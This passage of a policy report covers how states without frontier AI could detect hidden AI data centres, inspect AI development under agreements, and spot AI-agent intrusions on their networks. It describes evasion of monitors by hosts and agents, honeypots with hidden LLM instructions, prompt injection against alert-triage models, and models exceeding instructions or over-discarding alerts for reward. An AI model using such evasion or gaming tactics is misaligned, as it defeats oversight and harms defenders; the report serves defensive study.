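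### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well each method works as a data centre shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look out of place beside such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a twelve-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

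Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence for where detection fails comes mainly from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better with smaller sites. But a classifier can only classify the images it is given, so somebody has to decide where to look. Epoch AI warns that its search may miss obscure sites of up to 100 megawatts, ten times the size below which the classifier failed.

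A site of 10,000 H100s is large enough to matter because, on the same assumptions as for Omaha, it would reach California's threshold in about ten months. A site of 1,000 would take eight years. But if better methods keep halving the computing needed every eight months, then two years from now 1,250 chips could do the work of today's 10,000, and a government looking for 10-megawatt sites could miss smaller ones that matter.

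A developer can also split the work between sites. In *Import AI 398*, Clark (2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that cuts the communication needed between distant data centres about a hundredfold, and points out that this undermines policies that rely on watching large data centres. For example, a developer could spread 100,000 chips across twenty sites of 5,000, with each site drawing only about 5 megawatts. However, twenty sites need more builders, suppliers and technicians than one, so a higher risk of exposure by informants may offset the lower risk of detection by satellite.

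Active concealment makes a cluster of any size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100s, but do not rule it out. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) study the extreme case of a cluster hidden on the seabed. Once the cluster was running, its heat would disperse so well that infrared satellites would probably miss it outside shallow, calm water. Building it would be much more conspicuous, because it would need pressure vessels from a shipyard and a heavy power cable that perhaps twenty to thirty ships in the world can lay.

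Secrecy would also reduce the developer's computing performance. When Meta trained a Llama model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A failed cable is hard to replace on the seabed, so Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

Without inspections, a state can easily come to suspect a secret AI program abroad but will struggle to confirm it or rule it out. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* describes a high-security complex about ten times the size of the Pentagon, with signs of underground construction. These features would make it a suitable hiding place, but they don't show whether it contains AI chips. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a member of the US-China Commission recommended always assuming that China's best AI is "behind the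 curtain". This assumption may be prudent, but outside observation could never disprove it.

### Training and running

Everything so far concerns finding the places where companies train models. Finding the places where somebody runs one is far harder.

A cluster of 100,000 chips draws 130 to 180 megawatts. At the American average of about 1.2 kilowatts per home, that would supply 110,000 to 150,000 homes, as many as in a fair-sized city. A server with eight H100s, which can run many finished models, draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

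The largest models need somewhat more hardware and power. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes half a byte, the model occupies 1.4 terabytes, while a server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of GPU memory. Running the model would therefore take at least three such servers and about 30 kilowatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, even 100 kilowatts would be hard to pick out among the millions of businesses that use about as much. An attacker who rents access from a provider doesn't need their own server.

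Remote monitoring is therefore useful mainly before and during training. A government may learn from it that a powerful model is likely within a year or so, and who will own it. Once a company has published the weights, or a thief has copied them, watching buildings reveals almost nothing about who is using the model. A government that fears an attack has to look for it on its own networks.

### How much a government could hide

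The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much China could hide from the United States under a hypothetical agreement to control AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, the two governments would start with the giant data centres and trace most of the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. The group expects them to find 98.5% of existing chips.

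The AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that if China began preparing a year before the agreement, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a quotation in a reader's comment on the group's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. That would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips, and the upper figure exceeds Epoch AI's estimate for Omaha. Members of the group had different intuitions about secret projects and still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

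A state without its own AI should expect to do worse than this estimate, because the estimate assumes competent American enforcement and access to the manufacturers' records. Without that access, Epoch AI could name the owners of 78% of the chips. An arrangement to see sales records might help a small state more than better satellite pictures would.

These estimates cover the share of chips that could stay hidden, not the chance of finding a particular project, which depends on how many independent ways there are to notice it. If four independent methods each have a 30% chance of finding a project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But one precaution can defeat several methods at once. For instance, building underground with a private power supply would hide a site from both satellites and the electricity company.

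### The arms-control record

States without nuclear weapons have been able to detect other countries' nuclear tests for decades. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth that seismometers can record thousands of kilometres away. Norway has operated a large array of these instruments since the early 1970s, originally with American money. A wave reaches each instrument at a slightly different time, so analysts align the recordings and add them together. This strengthens the signal relative to random noise by a factor of up to √n for n instruments, or about 6.5 for the 42 now in Norway's main array. The time differences also show which direction the wave came from.

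The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 extended this approach to the whole world. The treaty has never entered into force, but most of its planned 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories are working. Of the stations, 170 are seismic, and the others detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material. All signatories can use the data, and they share the cost.

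North Korea's smallest declared test, in October 2006, had a force of less than one kiloton, compared with about fifteen for the Hiroshima bomb. More than twenty of the seismic stations recorded it, although the network was unfinished. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the test.

Nuclear test monitors could detect the explosion itself, and the strength of the signal indicated its size. AI development has no equivalent signal, since a model learning to break into networks gives off no more heat than one learning to translate. States could still share monitoring, as they did for nuclear tests. A dozen governments could pay for a common team to collect images and records of trade, and none of them would need to train a model.

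People outside government have already used commercial satellite images to make an important military discovery. In 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California used images from the company Planet to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in western China. The sites formed a regular grid, and many had dome-shaped shelters like those at a known Chinese missile training area. Within weeks, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami.

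US Strategic Command responded that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. But other countries no longer had to take the American government's word for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes images of data centres as a similar independent check on permits and company statements. These images don't show what the chips inside are doing, just as the earlier pictures showed silos but not how many would hold missiles.

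The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer parallel to a model's hidden abilities. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. American satellites photographed some of the buildings, but equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

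An accident in 1979 should have exposed the programme. Anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons plant, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised the US government, found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led the team that established that the anthrax had spread through the air.

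Western governments began to understand the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States had both run biological weapons programmes, so they knew how such weapons worked. That knowledge probably helped them question Pasechnik, but it had not been enough for them to find out what Soviet laboratories were doing before he defected.

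Human sources may also be important for watching AI development. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the CIA's journal, argues that they will become more important as AI makes technical spying cheap and floods intelligence services with noise and disinformation. Small states have some opportunities to find such sources, because their citizens work for frontier developers abroad. But an employee who passed on secrets could go to prison, and the developers might stop hiring from that country. Offering legal protection to people who come forward on their own is safer, but a government cannot rely on anyone doing so before a dangerous model is in use.

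## Inspecting AI development under an agreement

A state that could send inspectors into a foreign AI developer's offices and data centres would learn far more than it can from outside. But the developer has secrets to protect, and may show the inspectors only what suits it. Nuclear-armed states have the same problem with their warheads, and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, has helped work on it for years.

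### The UK-Norway Initiative

In 2007 British and Norwegian scientists began studying how a state without nuclear weapons could check that another state had dismantled a warhead. Inspectors can't look inside the warhead, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire the weapons.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an exercise the two governments held in Norway in June 2009. In it, an invented nuclear power, Torland, invited its neighbour Luvania to watch it take apart an "Odin" bomb. To avoid giving away real secrets, the countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear power and the British playing the inspectors, and used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The hosts controlled the visit tightly. The inspectors gave up their phones and watches and took notes on numbered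 pads, which the hosts read afterwards. The hosts supplied all the equipment, and their own staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched.

The most important piece of equipment was an information barrier, a device that shows the result of an agreed test without revealing the underlying measurement. This one tested whether a sealed container held the declared radioactive material. A detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays from the container, which depend on the material inside. A program compared them with the pattern for the declared material, switched on a green or red light, and deleted the data. A later version checks whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium is above an agreed threshold, because the exact ratio in a warhead may be secret. The scientists tried it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012.

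Inspectors can't rely on a green light if the host may have built the box to always show green. The host, in turn, worries that a box from the inspectors might secretly store the measurement. The two countries therefore designed the device together, using modules made from ordinary commercial parts. The inspectors could ask the host to replace modules and then examine the ones that had been removed.

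Random choice makes this a strong check. Suppose the host brings ten copies of a circuit board, and the inspectors draw lots to pick one for the device and take the other nine home. If the host has altered one board, there is a one in ten chance that the altered board is picked for the device. If the host has altered two or more, at least one goes home with the inspectors. But the check only works if the inspectors can recognise alterations, which is much harder in a modern computer chip than in a simple circuit.

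Norway played the inspector in an exercise at a British nuclear weapons site in December 2010, and it went less well. The hosts, instructed to put security first, provided no building plans and would not explain how the containers were made. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors could not tell whether material might leave by another route, how well their seals would work, or whether the host could fool the detector. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that a separate American and British exercise at about the same time also showed how easily the two sides could lose confidence in the process. All three countries are close allies, so rivals would presumably find such inspections harder.

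These difficulties arose because the host would not give the inspectors information they needed, such as where the doors were. Norway would have lacked this information even if it had nuclear weapons.

An inspector who learned how to design a warhead would still need plutonium to build one, but an inspector who copied a model's weights could run the model as soon as they had enough chips. Weights the size of Kimi K3's would fit on a portable drive. AI developers therefore have even more reason to insist on something like an information barrier.

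### Inspectors and laboratories from states without the weapons

International inspection already relies heavily on states that lack the weapons being inspected for. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends samples from its investigations to designated laboratories. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 of them in 24 countries, including Finland, Singapore and Switzerland. Most of these countries never declared a chemical arsenal. A chemist doesn't need a stockpile of sarin to identify it, because a sample can be compared with reference data.

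The OPCW requires laboratories to prove their competence in a proficiency test at least once in most years. A laboratory's last three results must be three As, or two As and a B. A country's wealth and good relations with the West don't help its laboratory pass. The Iranian and Pakistani laboratories got an A in each of their last three tests, while Japan's got two Cs and a B. A laboratory that falls short may keep its designation, but it receives no real samples until it improves. The OPCW also keeps secret which laboratory analysed which sample, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. This makes it harder for a government to pressure the right one.

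The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recruits its inspectors from its member states, most of which have no nuclear weapons. The inspectors check accounts, measure nuclear material, service cameras and seals, and collect samples. This work takes training, but not the ability to design a bomb. But when inspectors found weapon design documents in Iraq, the agency asked specialists from nuclear-armed states to interpret them. AI inspectors might need similar help with the most advanced models.

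### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections throughout the 1980s. Under the rules of the time, a state declared its nuclear material and inspectors checked that none had gone missing. They normally went only where the state said it kept the material. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, inspectors found the declared reactor fuel in order while Iraqi scientists in other buildings on the same site were working on enriching uranium for a bomb.

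After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Within months they had uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that employed thousands of people and had cost billions of dollars, with enrichment plants that Iraq had never declared. In June they photographed trucks carrying equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to stop the inspectors. Inspectors had lacked this access before the war. The United States had decades of experience in building bombs, but its intelligence agencies had missed much of the programme, including the plants. This was partly because Iraq was using an enrichment method that the Americans had abandoned after the Second World War.

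The IAEA then changed its rules. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared places, and required states to report new facilities as soon as they decided to build them. The Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that accept it to declare much more, from uranium mines to factories that make enrichment equipment. It also lets inspectors visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have accepted the protocol, but acceptance is voluntary. A state can also refuse a special inspection, as North Korea did in 1993 after samples had suggested that it was hiding plutonium.

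An AI agreement that opened only declared data centres to inspection would repeat the mistake. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this problem an asymmetric burden of proof, since finding one secret site proves cheating, but inspecting a hundred honest sites doesn't rule out a secret one. AI inspectors would also lack one of the best tools that came out of Iraq. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a data centre that trained a forbidden model last month looks exactly like one that didn't, so inspectors would need records made while the chips were running.

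### Counting chips and checking what they do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) divides inspection into two tasks, much as the experience in Iraq suggests. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the host says it is, and that no undeclared work is going on in known or hidden data centres. The main proposals are at very different stages of development, and the last column of the table is a rough judgement.

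| Proposal | What exists now | What needs research | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Makers' and sellers' records, but no international register | Identifiers and location checks that owners cannot fake | Auditors, and the right to visit and count |
| Power sensors | Laboratory tests | Whole data centres, and hosts that adapt | Sensors and simple software |
| Records of data traffic | Designs and early pilots | Full-scale equipment that both sides trust | Engineers and some trusted computers |
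| Checks built into chips | Some security features | Chips that resist tampering by their owners and makers | Specialists in chip security |
| On-site inspection | Long practice with nuclear and chemical sites | Ways to protect AI secrets during a visit | Trained staff and access |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Some national laws | Protection from the whistleblower's own government | Interviewers and legal guarantees |

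A register would track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner. It could start at the factories because few of them make such chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for makers and sellers to report every transfer and for each chip to carry a physical identifier, though chips already in use might need alterations. Inspectors would then visit data centres to count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in mid-2025 that secure checks inside the chips were at least two years away, so for now inspectors have to check in person.

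Timing a chip's replies could make some of these visits unnecessary. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by copying its secret identifying key and answering from another machine. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* called for a prototype of this method for AI chips because satellite positioning is easier to fake.

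A register shows who has chips but not how they use them. One way to find out is to measure the electric current the chips draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power cable of a single Nvidia chip running a small model. He recorded the current during permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating answers) and fitted a program to those recordings to flag anything different. The recordings included no training, but the program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between spells of permitted work, typically within three seconds. It used a standard statistical method from 2008, so an inspector would not need frontier AI to run it.

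The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if chips typically produced one every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would then have to combine readings from many chips or demand stronger evidence before investigating.

Kimpson also showed that a host could cheat by slipping some training into the sample of permitted work that the program uses to set its alarm level. When he added 90 seconds of training to a sample of about half an hour, the program missed all the hidden training in one of his tests and gave no sign that anything was wrong. As with the Norwegians in 2010, a good instrument isn't enough if the host controls the conditions in which it works.

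*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device at the boundary computes a hash of each message, a short fingerprint like those that programs use to check files. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the host keeps the messages. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the host must send the matching messages to a secure facility that checks them and reports only whether they comply. The host cannot substitute an innocent message, because its hash would be different.

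Inspectors would not need to check many. If a fraction p of the records is false and they check k of them at random, they find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one in a thousand of the host's records is false, checking 3,200 of them at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the site has sent a million messages or a trillion.

This resembles the information barrier and handles trust in a similar way. Neither side has to rely on a processor that the other might have altered. A passive splitter in the optical cable gives the host a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so it can confirm that they receive only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, but they think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The design also depends on guards and inspections to ensure that no other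 cable or disk leaves the building. It would stop a host from getting a secretly trained model out, but not from training one inside.

Inspectors could check the declared work by repeating part of it. They would take a saved copy of the model from partway through training, train it further on the declared data, and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. Repeating 1% of a training run that used all of Google's Omaha site for ninety days would take about 2,000 H100s for ninety days. That would cost tens of millions of dollars, which several states could share, and the chips could stay on the host's territory under joint guard. Small differences in how chips round numbers make exact repetition difficult, and researchers are still working on this problem.

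Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot of such a system on a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo makes verification hardware, so it has an interest in the field's success. It also hosted the chip that Kimpson tested. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

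Others hope cryptography can replace much of the hardware. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that it can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true in principle, but proving it for a large model still takes far more computing than running the model.

Frontier AI might matter most if the host hides a violation inside work it has openly declared. Training code can run to many thousands of lines, and a host with a very capable model could use the model to write code that looks harmless but isn't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting deceptive code and data as an unsolved problem. An inspector with weaker AI could miss such code, just as a defender with weaker AI misses flaws in software. Rules about what a model can do, rather than how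 a company trained it, would also require inspectors to test the model's behaviour, which takes different skills.

### Inspectors on site and people inside

Resident inspectors could make up for some weaknesses in the equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would place them in declared data centres alongside tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. If these measures could not provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The draft compares this rule to the one for American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless government inspectors are present. A state without its own AI could do many of the inspectors' tasks, since watching a door and checking that a machine is off do not require a frontier model.

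Employees know things that sensors cannot record. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soonest because they need no new technology, but are unsure how well these methods would work. That depends largely on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

California's Senate Bill 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, but not those who report to a foreign inspector. An agreement would have to create that protection and probably offer to resettle whistleblowers abroad, since a government that had ordered a violation would be unlikely to protect the person who exposed it. Interviews have a similar weakness. Iraqi scientists often spoke to inspectors with government minders in the room, and some of the most valuable information about Iraq's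 weapons came out only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan in 1995.

### Would the producer states let them in?

The case for neutral inspectors is that the United States and China don't trust each other. Each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying on its laboratories. Inspectors from Switzerland or Singapore might raise less suspicion, and a team from several countries would be harder for either side to control. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* lists verifying agreements as one of the jobs that middle powers could do, and offers around $10 million for work on these and other roles.

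Many governments want more than a supporting role. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* describes a September 2026 declaration in which leaders from twenty countries and the European Union asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance, roughly on the model of the IAEA. The United States and China did not sign the declaration. They agreed instead to hold their own talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which gives no one inspection rights.

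War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* explains why a producer state might refuse any inspection. If a government believes that a large lead in AI would give it a lasting advantage, it gains little from warning its rivals about what it is building. Inspection can also reveal more than compliance. Records of when chips are busy, for example, might show how quickly a country could expand its AI work in a crisis. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. The two governments also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

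Even if two rivals want inspections, they may not want anyone else to carry them out. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites for years without a neutral team. This is probably the best precedent for an agreement between the United States and China, and it suggests that the two might not need other states as inspectors.

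But the same treaty needed the consent of other countries. The United States had missiles in Britain, West Germany, Italy and Belgium and had planned to put some in the Netherlands, so all five governments had to agree to admit Soviet inspectors. According to War on the Rocks, a real AI agreement would likewise depend on the states that host chips and cloud services. A small country with a large foreign data centre could insist on taking part in any inspection there. Countries that make essential parts or machines for the chip industry have a stronger position because they could make sales conditional on a register, although a producer state might retaliate or find another supplier.

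Such leverage is unlikely to get inspectors into an American or Chinese laboratory if both governments oppose it. If the two governments later want an agreement, they will need equipment and procedures that already work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. A state without its own AI can contribute now, as Norway did, by building prototypes with a partner, practising as both host and inspector, and training people who know how each side might cheat.

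## Noticing an intrusion on the state's own networks

A government can look for intruders on its own networks without anyone's permission. It can record what happens on its computers, and it knows better than any outsider what should be happening on them.

The basic record is the log, a list of events such as logins, newly started programs and connections between machines. A large government network can log a hundred million events a day, almost all of them harmless. Defenders find the harmful ones by looking for traces of known attacks, noticing unusual behaviour, setting traps and having people investigate. Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery.

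### Known signatures

The simplest method compares each new file or connection with a list of signatures from earlier attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the internet address of a server that attackers have used. It is fast and raises few false alarms. This method also suits small states, because once one victim shares a signature, everyone else can use it without understanding the attack.

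But a signature can be made only after somebody has suffered the attack, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect signatures of AI agents to be harder to find and to go out of date sooner. Malicious programs that rewrite themselves already existed, but making one used to take a specialist. In 2025 Google documented PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program containing an instruction for Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire code every hour, so a signature of the file would be useless an hour later.

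PROMPTFLUX still had to contact Gemini, and a tax office could easily flag a connection from its payroll server to an AI provider. An agent that runs on the attacker's own computers would not leave that trace. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) advises defenders to look for unusual behaviour as well as fixed traces, though this advice is mainly about human attackers. Kutscher is a vice president at Mandiant, a Google company that investigates intrusions.

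### Unusual behaviour

Monitoring software can learn what is normal for each person and machine, and raise an alert when activity differs enough from it. For example, an accountant who usually opens fifty files a day would trigger an alert by opening 5,000 in one night. This method can expose an attack that nobody has seen before. It can also catch an intruder who uses only the victim's own administrative tools instead of malicious software. But it raises more false alarms, because legitimate work is sometimes unusual too.

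Mittelsteadt and colleagues think agents could weaken this method too. An agent can vary its actions so much that no pattern forms, or keep each one small enough not to trigger an alert. It can also hide among the AI agents that organisations now use to run their networks. Those agents work quickly and at all hours, so their ordinary activity can look like an attack. A government can reduce this problem by giving each of its agents a separate account and a narrow job. The software should then flag a backup agent that starts changing passwords.

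Attackers have to work slowly to avoid alerts. If the software raises an alert at 20 failed logins an hour, a cautious intruder can make at most 19 an hour, or 456 a day, instead of thousands a minute. So even an alert that never goes off may give the other defences more time to work. However, boredom won't make an AI agent give up, and its operator spends very little while it waits.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the NCSC found attacks by current models to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Noisy attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity, such as long runs of failed attempts.

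Later evidence suggests that this noise helps only defenders with good monitoring. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise on a copy of the institute's research platform, with the same detection systems. AISI gave frontier models an ordinary researcher's access and asked them to reach information that a researcher should not see. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the models' activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. This was one exercise on one network, but a ministry with only the basic system would have had no warning.

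It is unclear whether the newest models are quieter. The ones that solved Zero Energy had no security team to hide from, so those runs are weak evidence either way. An attacker can also tell an agent to be careful, and a more capable model will probably be better at avoiding notice, so a government would be unwise to assume that AI attacks will stay noisy.

### Decoys and what they have caught

Decoy systems, or honeypots, have been used since at least the 1980s. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, followed up a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts and found an intruder. He filled a directory with invented documents about missile defence. The intruder, a West German who was selling what he found to the KGB, stayed connected long enough for the authorities to trace him.

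A decoy can be anything from one fake password to an imitation of a whole network. Mittelsteadt and colleagues put the cost at between a few thousand dollars and several million. Decoys produce almost no false alarms, but they detect only intruders who happen to touch them.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built a decoy server to catch AI agents. The server contained hidden instructions to run an unusual command. A language model might obey them, but an ordinary attack program cannot read them and a person would probably be suspicious. The server also measured how fast each visitor replied, because agents reply much faster than people.

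*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), by Palisade's Reworr and Volkov, reports 8,130,731 attacks in about three months, of which eight may have come from AI agents. By early 2026 the honeypot had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and 14 possible agents, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. Both tests for AI agents were positive in only three of those cases.

That is about one possible agent per 1.5 million attempts. Palisade's post *Hunting for AI Hackers LLM Agent Honeypot* calls AI hacking agents "real but rare". It also describes a visitor that obeyed the hidden instructions but replied so slowly that it was probably human.

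The true number of agents could be much higher. A decoy on the open internet mostly attracts automated scans for easy targets, and a group trying to break into a foreign ministry has no reason to visit it. The tests also miss agents that ignore the hidden instructions, and attacks in which a person uses AI for only part of the work. These counts end well before November 2026, when NCSC received a surge of reports of AI-assisted attacks.

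*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes newer decoy services that offer something an attacker wants, such as passwords, but first require the visitor to do something revealing. They don't rely on the agent obeying hidden instructions, which models are increasingly good at rejecting. One kind asks for a written record of the change the visitor wants to make. The researchers used the answers and other clues to identify the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time. They tested this only on agents they ran themselves, so nobody yet knows how many real attackers such decoys would catch.

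Attacking agents can also recognise decoys better when told what to look for. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent identified 97% of freely available decoys when its instructions included clues, compared with 19% without them. A state that installs a standard decoy unchanged should therefore expect careful attackers to avoid it. A retired server from one of its own ministries, refilled with false data, would probably be more convincing.

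Decoys may be particularly useful against unaligned AI. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing them near things that an agent outside human control would need, such as computing power, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency. A state can also put decoys where its own AI agents have no reason to go. If an imported model that is supposed to be sorting email opens a fake file of administrator passwords, something is wrong, whether an enemy has taken it over or it is exceeding its instructions on its own.

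### Human investigation

An alert only means that something may be wrong. An investigator has to find out whether the activity has an innocent explanation, what else the account involved has done, and which other machines it has reached. Much of this depends on local knowledge. A burst of logins at 2 a.m. may be an attack or a software update, and the quickest way to find out may be to ask the person responsible for updates. Good investigators also search the logs for intruders who set off no alert.

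In power stations and waterworks, the same alarm may indicate an attack, a faulty pump or a normal change in pressure. Telling these apart requires someone who understands both the computers and the plant. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, few sites have such people, and only 26% of specialists in industrial systems rate their own ability to detect relevant threats as highly effective. A foreign AI model would have no information about how a particular waterworks normally behaves unless somebody gave it the records.

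People can't keep up with the fastest attacks. Often one criminal group breaks in and hands access to another, which steals or encrypts the data. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median time between the break-in and the handover at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Human criminals achieved this by preparing the second group's tools in advance. An investigator who arrives ten minutes later can still find out what happened, but software has to take the first steps to contain the attack.

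Agents could also make it harder to decide what to investigate. Security teams now investigate attacks that look skilful and leave the crude ones to software. If agents make skilful attacks easy, far more of them will seem to need a person's attention. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and never looked at 67% of them. Spending ten minutes on each alert would take 747 hours of work a day.

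### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a government network logs 100 million events a day, 10 of them hostile. A detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the harmless events. This sounds like an excellent detector, but it produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. If N is the number of events, h the number of hostile ones, d the share of those that the detector catches and f its false alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are real is

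hd / (hd + (N − h)f) = 9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Checking all 1,009 daily alerts at ten minutes each takes 168 hours, which would require about thirty full-time analysts to cover every day of the week. Detecting the tenth hostile event would add only ten minutes of work, but it would not make the real alerts easier to find among the false ones.

Now suppose the government runs a modest AI model that sorts the alerts before anyone sees them. The model removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones. About 50 false alarms and 8 or 9 real ones remain each day. Checking them takes about 10 hours, which two analysts could do.

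| Situation | Real alerts left | False alarms left | Hours of work a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9 | 1,000 | 168 |
| Model removes 95% of false alarms | 8.6 | 50 | 10 |
| Model removes half of false alarms | 8.6 | 500 | 85 |
| Detector alone, 100 times as many hostile events | 900 | 1,000 | 317 |
| Model removes 95% of false alarms, 100 times as many hostile events | 855 | 50 | 151 |

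But in making this saving, the model also discards about one real alert every two days. That may not matter much if an intruder sets off several alerts, but it could be serious if there is only one.

Removing 95% of false alarms is also a better result than those in the trials Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe. In one exercise, an experimental AI assistant halved the number of alerts people had to review and cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. In another test, analysts with AI help finished investigations 45 to 61% faster, and more accurately, than analysts without it. A government might therefore expect something closer to the 85 hours in the table at first, although faster investigations would reduce that figure further.

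As the last row of the table shows, filtering helps much less when the real attacks multiply. The model correctly keeps 855 alerts, and people have to deal with them. The government then needs software that groups alerts from the same intrusion, so that an analyst can investigate one case instead of a hundred alerts. It also needs to stop more of the attacks before they trigger alerts.

An AI that sorts alerts can become a target, because it reads text that the attacker may have written. For instance, a file name could contain an instruction to treat the alert as harmless. The model may also discard too many alerts because its developers rewarded it for shortening the list. A useful precaution is to mix known hostile events into the alerts every day. If the model normally keeps 19 out of 20 of these events and one morning keeps only 10, staff should investigate.

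A modest model can be enough to sort the detector's alerts because it only has to recognise most of the ordinary events, and a person checks the rest. But it doesn't help when the detector misses an intrusion and raises no alert.

### Weaker parties that found stronger parties' tools

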